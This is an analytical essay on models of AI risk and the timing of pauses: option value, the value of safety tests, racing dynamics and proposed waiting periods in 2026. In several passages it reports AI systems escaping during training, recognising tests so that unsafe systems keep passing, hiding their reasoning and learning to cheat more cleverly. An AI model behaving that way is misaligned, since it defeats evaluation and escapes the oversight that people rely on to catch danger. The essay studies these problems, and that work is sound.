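Some of the danger comes from making a discovery or testing a new system, and would stop if research stopped. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to Aschenbrenner's original model. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he thinks the most worrying risks come from technological growth rather than consumption, so a model that ties risk to consumption gives little reason to expect them to fall. *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* replies that ideas in research reports do no direct damage until somebody implements them. This reply is weak in the case of AI, because researchers have to build and run a system to study it, and in 2026 agents escaped during tests and training.

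Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) represent such risk with a hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of research. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, and speed has no direct effect on the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. This might happen if researchers had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

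Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the prospect of a richer future gives people a reason to be more careful now, which can outweigh the danger of hurrying. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate stays positive as long as existing technology carries any risk.

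The growth rate that minimizes total hazard could be positive but still slower than today's. Suppose that, at the present speed, experiments add four times as much hazard as existing technology, and ζ is 2. If s is the speed as a multiple of today's, total hazard is proportional to 1/s + 4s, which is lowest at half the present speed. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slowing down can reduce total hazard if AI experiments are the main danger, even though stagnation would increase it.

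The planner may also be an overly optimistic model of government. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries can be driven to build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how rich they are.

### Missing dates and evidence

None of these models estimates when somebody will be able to build a dangerous AI. In Jones's model, the decision to launch happens today, and Growiec and Prettner's model starts when AI takes over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how speed changes total risk, but they don't say where on the hazard curve the world is now or how long the dangerous period will last.

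There is also little evidence for the inputs. Nobody has observed 30% growth in a fully automated economy, and estimates of γ come from people's choices about ordinary income and saving. Growiec and Prettner call applying such estimates to extinction "uncharted territory". Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, which would lower the risks they accept.

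The planner in Jones's model also knows the size of the risk from the start and never learns anything new about it. Houlden suggests that if nobody knows whether an AI is dangerous, a pause could be valuable for what people learn in the meantime, even if it doesn't make the AI safer.

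## When waiting for more confidence is rational

In most of the models so far, waiting helps because researchers make the system less dangerous. Bostrom points out that safety work can also show how dangerous a system already is, which is the benefit Houlden had in mind.

Waiting for information makes sense only for someone who might decide not to launch. A laboratory that is committed to a launch date gains nothing from a test, however accurate, because it will launch whatever the result, though it still benefits from fixing the AI.

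### Option value

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They compared developing wild land, which is irreversible, with preserving it for now, which leaves the choice open. If the planner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

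Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give an example in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can build a factory for $1,600, and can't get the money back. The factory makes one widget a year, which sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $600 on average, after subtracting the cost of the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money, which is $173 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

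All of that gain comes from avoiding the bad case. If the higher price were $400 instead of $300, both plans would be worth $500 more, and waiting would still gain $173.

The same reasoning applies to launching an AI system. Let a successful launch be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, let p be the chance that a launch succeeds, and let v be the value of holding back. Somebody who decides now gets the larger of p and v. Somebody who decides after a test gets the larger of p′ and v, where p′ is the chance of success in the light of the result. The option value is the difference between the two on average:

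option value = E[max(p′, v)] − max(p, v)

Here E means the average over all possible test results. The option value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the test. It is zero if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

This formula leaves out the harm done by waiting. Arrow and Fisher's wilderness can still be developed next year, but some of the people who could have benefited from a launch now will die before a later one. Waiting is therefore partly irreversible too, and it is rational only if the option value is larger than what people lose in the meantime.

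### Adopting a technology while learning about it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a technology that can spread through the economy one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but a disaster may reveal that it is harmful. Each sector using it may then be unable to switch back, in which case the sector suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. The paper's example is a school system that can't get rid of language models even after they clearly harm learning.

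A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology when

extra output today > μ × λ × η × loss

where μ is the chance that a disaster is on its way, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the loss is the discounted value of the old output the sector gives up plus the net damage it suffers. As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more optimistic. The belief μ changes at the rate

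dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%. This is about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because μ is meant to cover lesser harms too. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table applies their formula to these inputs.

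| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is on its way | Sectors using the technology if it grows by 2.6% | Sectors using it if it grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts very slowly and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A faster-growing technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy, because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and because more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. With a discount rate of 4%, a one-year delay loses about 1.4% of the technology's total discounted output if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 0.2% if it grows by 3.8%.

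The result depends on the damage being large. If the harm in a sector is smaller than the output the new technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. But if nobody knows how large the damage would be, any chance that it is large makes it best to wait longer, even when the average damage is small.

Private firms would move faster than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms whose own loss is the square root of the damage to society, so if the damage were four times a sector's output, a firm there would count only twice the output. In the 2.6% case, every sector would have adopted the technology after about 31 years instead of 43. The firms that cause the most harm might adopt first, if little of it falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors can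 use the technology at once and the others have to wait. A sandbox would be less useful against a misaligned AI, which might not stay in the sector that adopted it.

These delays of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be applied to AGI. In this model, waiting means losing only some extra output, and nobody dies of disease or in a nuclear war because the technology came late. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. That is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, which people can recognise early, but much less reasonable for misalignment. If nobody builds a system above the capability threshold, another year without a catastrophe is very little evidence about whether such a system would be aligned. The evidence would have to come from research on weaker systems or from tests on a finished one.

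Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could teach people more, which might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. They leave this to future work, along with the possibility that early use raises the risk.

### The value of one more test

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that safe systems pass a certain test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 40% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, each pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. One pass raises the chance that it is safe from 50% to 70%, a second independent pass raises it to 85%, and a third to 93%. A failure changes the odds much more than a pass does, dividing them by 12.

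Now let holding back be worth 0.5, halfway between catastrophe and success. After one pass, launching is worth 0.70. The alternative is to wait a year, repeat the test, launch if the system passes and hold back if it fails. The system has a 79% chance of passing again, and a launch would then succeed 85% of the time. It has a 21% chance of failing, which leaves the 0.5 for holding back. The plan is worth

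0.787 × 0.849 + 0.213 × 0.5 = 0.775

This value is lost if something destroys everything during the year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is below 1 − 0.704/0.775, or about 9%. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of passes, each time allowing for only one more test.

| Passes so far | Chance that the system is safe | Value of launching now | Value of waiting for one more test | Highest yearly risk worth running for it |
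|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 22% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 9% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.93 | None |

After three passes, a single further test is worthless because its result wouldn't change the decision. Even if the system failed, the chance that it is safe would drop to 53%, which is still better than the 0.5 for holding back, so the developer should launch anyway.

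The second test is worth as much as a repair that cuts the deployment risk from 30% to 22.5%. It prevents some bad launches, though it doesn't make any system safer. It also prevents a few good launches, because one safe system in twenty fails the test by accident.

Whether a test is worth waiting for depends heavily on v, the value of holding back. After one pass, the next result can change the decision only if v is between about 0.17 and 0.85. Somebody who sets v at 0.9 won't launch even after a second pass. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, holding back is worth 40 years out of 1,400, so v is about 0.03. On those figures, a failed test wouldn't justify giving up superintelligence for good, but it could still justify delaying the launch to keep working on the system.

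The example also assumes that a failed test would stop the launch. If investors, a government or fear of a rival would make the developer launch anyway, the second test is worth nothing and the year of waiting is wasted. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would act on the result, the test is worth half as much, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 9% to about 5%.

### Repeated passes

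The rise from 70% to 85% and then 93% requires each test to be independent of the last. If an unsafe system that has passed once always passes again, perhaps because it has worked out what the testers are looking for, a second pass slightly lowers the chance that the system is safe, from 70.4% to 69.3%. This happens because safe systems still occasionally fail by accident, while unsafe systems that passed the first test never fail the second.

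A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose that 30% of unsafe systems recognise every test and always pass, and the other 70% pass only one time in seven, which gives the same 40% pass rate on the first test. A second pass raises the chance of safety to 74%, and further passes take it no higher. To become more confident, the developer would need a different kind of test.

Some evidence suggests that this problem is getting worse. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn that testing before deployment is becoming harder because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In the Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argued that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. If so, a test provides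 weaker evidence once the developer has also used it for training. Neither source measures how many unsafe systems would pass, which is the most important number for this calculation.

### Bostrom's testing policy

The basic multiphase model assumes that the decision-maker knows how risky the system is when AGI first becomes available. Bostrom drops this assumption in a later version. The initial risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk as in the basic version.

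The system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20% of its current level. The chance of failing equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 40% of the time. When the first test arrives, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the decision-maker's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

If tests are tied to progress, they are frequent at first and then become rare. With the invented rates from the earlier multiphase example, five tests would take place in the first fifteen months and a sixth about eight months later. After that, they would come about every two years. In the final stage, when safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the next test could be 22 years away.

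| First five results | Estimated risk after the fifth test |
|---|---|
| All passes | 4% |
| No tests at all | 16% |
| All failures | 31% |

The middle row shows the risk that safety work alone would achieve by the same date. The other two rows differ only because of information, since the repairs are the same in every case.

To find the best plan, Bostrom divides time into steps of about eighteen days. At each step the decision-maker can launch or wait. He works backwards from a final date, comparing the value of launching with the value of waiting for each possible set of beliefs. This gives a policy for what to do after any run of results, whereas the earlier models gave a single date. In most of his scenarios, the policy leads to a short pause, usually of no more than a year or two unless the system was very risky to begin with.

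Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for someone with the same initial uncertainty but no tests. Testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes because a safe system is released sooner and sometimes because a dangerous one is held back longer. The percentage gains are small, which he attributes partly to his tests being few and weak. The tests are much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

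His model also assumes that the test results are independent of each other for a given level of risk. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, five passes in a row would be compatible with a risk well above 4%. He also says that testing is only useful if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. OpenAI seems to have done so when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but giving up a system worth trillions of dollars would be harder than giving up one planned release.

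### Evidence that arrives too late

The case for waiting fails if decisive evidence never arrives in time. Yudkowsky argues a version of this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so leaving is socially safe.

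Yudkowsky predicts that AGI will have no such alarm. There will be signs that it is coming, but people will always be able to dispute them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can't see it coming, Yudkowsky argues, outsiders have little chance. He also recalls asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two answered.

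In all his historical cases the technology came early, and he concedes that people had also called flight decades away when it was. Still, his prediction of lasting disagreement has held up. Nine years later, forecasters have far better measurements, but the hazard rates implied by their dates for powerful AI still differ by a factor of about forty.

Tests don't settle disagreements quickly either. Suppose two advisers accept the pass rates of the invented test, but one begins 90% sure that the system is safe and the other only 10% sure. After two independent passes, the first is 98% sure and the second 39%. If holding back is worth 0.5, the first should vote to launch and the second to refuse, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

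However, Yudkowsky's essay is about signs that AGI is near, and it argues against putting off alignment research until such a sign appears. A developer that tests its own finished system is in a different position because it can act on a bad result without convincing anyone else. His argument is much stronger against a plan that needs many governments or companies to agree that the danger is real.

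Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that people have to act without settling several basic debates about AI safety, because those debates will remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks the time to pause is now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) writes that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, though according to *Media Monitor* (2026) he doesn't claim that the figure is precise. He lists four skills that a superintelligent system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, planning together with other agents, and hiding its thoughts from people. He says the last is increasingly common in the most capable models. Of the four, it would also most reduce what we can learn from a model passing a test.

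Taken strictly, Irving's premise weakens one argument for a pause. If the debates can't be settled in time, a pause will not end with everybody knowing whether superintelligence is safe, so its option value is small. The pause then has to be justified by repairs made during it, or by the claim that holding back is better than going ahead. A less strict reading helps Irving, because the answers may come too late only in the sense that capability is advancing faster than safety research. A pause would then give the research a chance to catch up.

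Pausing is also easier to reverse than launching, because people can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary but can't recall a misaligned system that has killed everyone. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore favours pausing when the two look equally good on current evidence and there is some prospect of learning more, though it doesn't settle how long the pause should last.

Some people hope for a warning shot instead, meaning a smaller disaster that convinces everybody. If warnings arrive at a constant rate w and catastrophes at a rate h, the chance that a warning comes first is

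w / (w + h)

With invented rates of 30% a year for warnings and 3% for catastrophes, that chance is 91%. If both rates are 10%, it is 50%. People also have to respond. If they would act on only half of all warnings, the chance that the first warning comes in time and works is about 45% in the first case and 25% in the second. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". AI agents had already broken into real systems several times that year, and one more incident of the same kind would probably persuade few people who were unmoved by the earlier ones.

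Christiano's proposal comes closest to what the option-value argument recommends. He thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down again later, when it matters most. That would be worthwhile even if the slowdown produced no new evidence. In the test example, raising the chance that a failed test is obeyed from 50% to 100% doubles the test's value.

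### Postponing forever

Bostrom gives two ways in which sensibly waiting for more evidence might turn into a permanent delay. The first is a bias that makes people exaggerate immediate downsides. Somebody who has resolved to swim may balk at the cold water, and ordinary discounting would explain this only if they discounted the future by something like 50% a minute. The people in charge of a launch may likewise think "not today" when the day comes, and again on every later date.

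Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk, safety work no longer reduces that risk, and the background hazard is 2% a year. Launching now is better than launching next year, which would carry a total risk of about 12%. But a decision-maker who counts any risk this year double sees 20% for launching now and 14% for waiting (4% this year and 10% next). So they wait, and next year they face the same choice. After twenty years of waiting, there is a 33% chance that the background hazard has already caused a catastrophe.

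The other mechanism works even if everyone is rational. If the people who control deployment are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may prefer to wait for decades, and so will its successors. For example, a 45-year-old might care only about length of life, have a 0.3% chance of dying this year, and expect that chance to double every eight years. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, then under Bostrom's assumptions about life after a launch, this person should want to wait about 18 years and launch at a risk of 20%. A committee that always consists of such 45-year-olds will wait 48 years, until the risk is 4%. A committee of healthy 20-year-olds would never launch, because a launch can't lower their death rate.

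Whether that is a mistake depends on whose interests count. It is bad for today's 45-year-olds, most of whom would die before the launch, but someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival might welcome it.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay. He is more concerned about cases where a single dominant developer or an international body has wide discretion over the date. He also warns that a pause that comes too early could look pointless in hindsight and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. Warnings that nobody heeds also discredit the people who gave them if no catastrophe follows.

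Perpetual postponement is currently the less urgent of the two dangers, since several companies are racing to build these systems and none has stopped for long. But it is a fair objection to any plan that consists only of waiting for confidence. In the test example, three straight passes are enough to justify a launch, but a developer who insisted on 99% confidence would need at least six. If unsafe systems can recognise the test, no number of passes would be enough.

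An end date is one protection against this. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040, so that society has more time to prepare. A deadline limits how long people can procrastinate, though at today's death rate roughly a tenth of everyone now alive would die before then. A policy like Bostrom's has the advantage that it can take account of what researchers learn in the 2030s, which a date chosen in 2026 can't.

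Yudkowsky wants something similar from people who say they will work on alignment later. If they were serious, he argues, they would have a schedule showing what they will do and when they will start. He suggests that every six months they spend a couple of hours on their best alignment plan and publish it even though it isn't good enough. A developer that puts off a launch, or a government that puts off a pause, could likewise write down in advance which results would change its mind and when it will next decide.

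## What waiting achieves when rivals do not wait

A developer that pauses removes only its own share of the hazard. In the earlier example of five developers with a 1% yearly risk each, the combined risk falls from 4.9% to 3.9% if one stops. If the developer that stops was in the lead, a less careful one may now launch first.

### The risk of being overtaken

Suppose a developer's system carries a 20% deployment risk today, and six months of safety work would cut that to 15%. A rival might launch during those six months, and its system carries a 40% risk. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Assume also that the first launch settles everything, for good or ill. If z is the chance that the rival gets there first, the total risk of waiting is

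z × 40% + (1 − z) × 15%

This is lower than 20% only if z is below 20%. In general, the break-even chance of being overtaken is

z* = (R₀ − R₁) / (R_rival − R₁)

where R₀ is the developer's own risk today, R₁ is its risk after the pause, and R_rival is the rival's risk. In the next table, R₀ is always 20%.

| Own risk after the pause | Rival's risk | Waiting pays if the chance of being overtaken is below |
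|---|---|---|
| 18% | 40% | 9% |
| 15% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 15% | 100% | 6% |

If the rival's risk is 20% or less, waiting is always the better choice, because being overtaken is no worse than launching today. The decision therefore depends on a developer's opinion of its rivals as well as on its own safety work. Suppose two developers are equally careful, and each would cut its risk from 20% to 15% by waiting. Both should wait, but if each wrongly puts the other's risk at 40% and the chance of being overtaken at 30%, both will launch immediately.

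A chance of 20% in six months is a hazard of about 45% a year. The developer can also choose the length of the pause. If its own risk R falls at a rate g and the hazard of being overtaken is λ, waiting a little longer pays as long as

g × R > λ × (R_rival − R)

so it should launch when its risk has fallen to

R* = R_rival × λ / (λ + g)

This is Binder's L/(L + g) multiplied by the rival's risk, because being overtaken only sometimes ends in catastrophe. A fall from 20% to 15% in six months means g is 0.58 a year. If λ is 20% a year and safety work continues at that pace, the best pause lasts about 14 months, by which point the developer's risk at launch has fallen to 10%. If λ is 58% a year or more, the developer should launch immediately.

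Like the clock argument, the 20% break-even assumes that the developer's successful launch stops the rival. If it stopped the rival only half the time, and the developer would not launch after a rival had launched successfully, waiting would be better as long as the chance of being overtaken was below 56%. If it never stopped the rival, waiting would always be better.

### More rivals and more information

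So far the rival's carefulness has been fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) instead lets every team choose how careful to be in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

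A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If teams don't mind who wins, e is 0 and no team has a reason to skimp on safety. μ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ times that amount, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

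s = μ / (n × e)

or at full safety, if that comes to more than 1. Twice as many teams means half as much safety. If each team knows its own ability, it chooses

s = c / ((n − 1) × e + 1)

If every team knows the others' abilities, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows. The next table gives the chance of disaster for bitter enemies (e = 1) when μ is 2.

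| Teams | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here. Weak teams that know they are weak cut safety to stay in contention, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to do the same. More rivals usually make the race more dangerous too, except when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own ability. With e at 0.05 and μ at 1, adding a third team to a two-team race lowers the risk from 37% to 32%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions while staying in contention.

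The model is simple, with one race, one winner and no way to make a binding agreement. It also covers only information about the teams' abilities. If inspectors confirmed that a rival was holding back, the teams would have a different kind of information, which might let them all slow down.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways a pause could happen and finds that the ones that could last longest also have the worst side effects.

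| Pause | What ends it | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead | A competitor catches up | Too short if the race is close |
| A government imposes a moratorium | A political decision | Box-ticking, a shift to military AI, a ban that outlasts its purpose |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | A joint decision, or cheating | Secret projects, oppressive enforcement, permanent abandonment |

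He finds a voluntary pause by the leader relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and can't easily become permanent. If the case for more caution is very clear, the competitor that catches up might agree to stop as well. But he puts the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who holds it.

A national moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security would push the work into military projects, where it would get less outside scrutiny and the alignment research might be less competent. Bostrom expects a moratorium designed by officials for practical reasons to be easier to lift than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. In theory, a rule that allows deployment once a system meets a safety standard would be better than a ban, but he doubts anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

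An international ban with good inspections could avoid the military loophole. But a ban strict enough to work would stop the research in every country, making it hard to escape if it were a mistake, while a lax one would let development continue in the least cooperative states. Bostrom also considers a smaller deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

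Any of these pauses can also create an overhang, a store of progress that developers can use once the pause ends. Suppose a two-year pause stops companies from training larger models, but algorithms still improve threefold a year and the stock of chips doubles every year. When the pause ends, developers can use 36 times as much effective computing power as when it began. If they catch up immediately, the pause delays a system that would have arrived six months into it by 18 months, but does not delay one that would have arrived in the third year.

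A jump of that size would also leave people without experience of the systems in between, which would make the first critical try harder. In the worst case Bostrom mentions, a pause holds until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and nobody can control it after that. A pause that also covered algorithms and chip production would lead to a smaller jump when it ended, but would need much more intrusive enforcement.

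### The pauses of 2026

The clearest case of a leader giving up some of its lead by waiting is Anthropic's Mythos model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI also chose to delay when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though that decision concerned one release.

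The US government imposed its own halt in June. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that the White House used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline, and that they were still offline a week later. Officials said that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz replies that this consisted of asking the model to fix insecure code, and that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at programming. If he is right, the episode illustrates Bostrom's worry about badly designed regulation, because it stopped people from using two models without stopping research on the next ones.

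On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The article also lists four Gemini 4 models that Google had released since mid-October.

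Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough to resume. The company's stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but no outsider can check the dates. This weakens the pause as a signal, because a rival that can't verify a delay has little reason to match it.

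### What a 60-day wait would gain

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a broader proposal to slow all frontier AI development through independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

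The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, adds a proposal for a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a rule could work. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. Training could continue in the meantime. Blocking it would create an overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The hash shows when a version existed, but somebody would still have to check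 what the company's staff were using it for.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the speed limit would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). It uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI sooner. A 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

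A toy version shows why the delay is still longer than a single wait. Let v be the speed of research, and suppose that it grows in proportion to the speed achieved one waiting period L ago:

dv/dt = k × v(t − L)

Research speed then settles into steady growth at a rate r that satisfies

r = k × exp(−r × L)

In this illustration, which is not a forecast, speed doubles every four months without a wait, and superintelligence arrives once speed has risen tenfold.

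| Wait before internal use | Research speed doubles every | Time to a tenfold rise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 13.3 months | None |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 14.3 months | 1 month |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 17.3 months | 4 months |
| 9 months | 8.4 months | 27.9 months | 15 months |
| 17 months | 11.3 months | 37.6 months | 24 months |

The lag slows growth throughout the takeoff, so for short waits the delay is roughly twice the wait. The nine-month row matches a rule the AI Futures Project has suggested, which would let only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier help with AI research. A one-year delay would require a wait of about seven months.

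*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland uses his group's own model, so the agreement with Gould and Bostock isn't independent confirmation. He also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

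By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Delaying a single training run therefore achieves much less than applying a 14-day wait to every new model.

The date of takeoff is far less certain than the effect of the wait. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changes one assumption in a model derived from the AI Futures Project's, so that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a research result will be useful in practice. This moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, or about five times the effect of the 60-day wait. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally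 already contradict the fastest forecasts. But slower progress hardly changes what the wait gains. If research speed in the toy model doubled once a year, a 60-day wait would still gain about four months, on top of more than three years.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that are as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

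Gould and Bostock think his present proposals would gain much less than a year. Lifland thinks even a year or two wouldn't be enough, and that making the risk very small would take many years. The next table starts from a deployment risk of 20%. It compares the hypothetical rate from the break-even example, a 44% cut in the remaining risk each year, with a slower rate.

| Extra time for safety work | Risk if each year removes 44% | Risk if each year removes 10% |
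|---|---|---|
| 126 days | 16% | 19% |
| 1 year | 11% | 18% |
| 2 years | 6% | 16% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 7% |

Amodei's claim therefore assumes that safety research will be very productive in the next few years, while Lifland's assumes slower progress and a stricter standard for what counts as safe. Nobody has measured how fast safety research progresses, so the evidence doesn't show which of them is right.

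They also disagree about whether the United States can slow down alone. Lifland thinks the US lead over China is far too short for the delay he wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six to seven months, but thinks it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't build on American progress, for instance by training on the outputs of US models. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones will have less to copy, so they would probably slow down too. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

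Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is seven months and that Chinese developers could advance at 70% of the present American pace on their own. If US companies stopped completely, China would catch up in ten months. If they continued at half speed, China would take 35 months, and by then the slowdown would have delayed the American frontier by about a year and a half. If they continued at 70% speed, China would never catch up. So a slowdown can gain more time than a full stop, and these figures are compatible with Amodei's year or two, though not with many years. The estimate is least reassuring for AI agents that write software, where, in ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have copied most and are closest behind. This skill also matters most for automating AI research.

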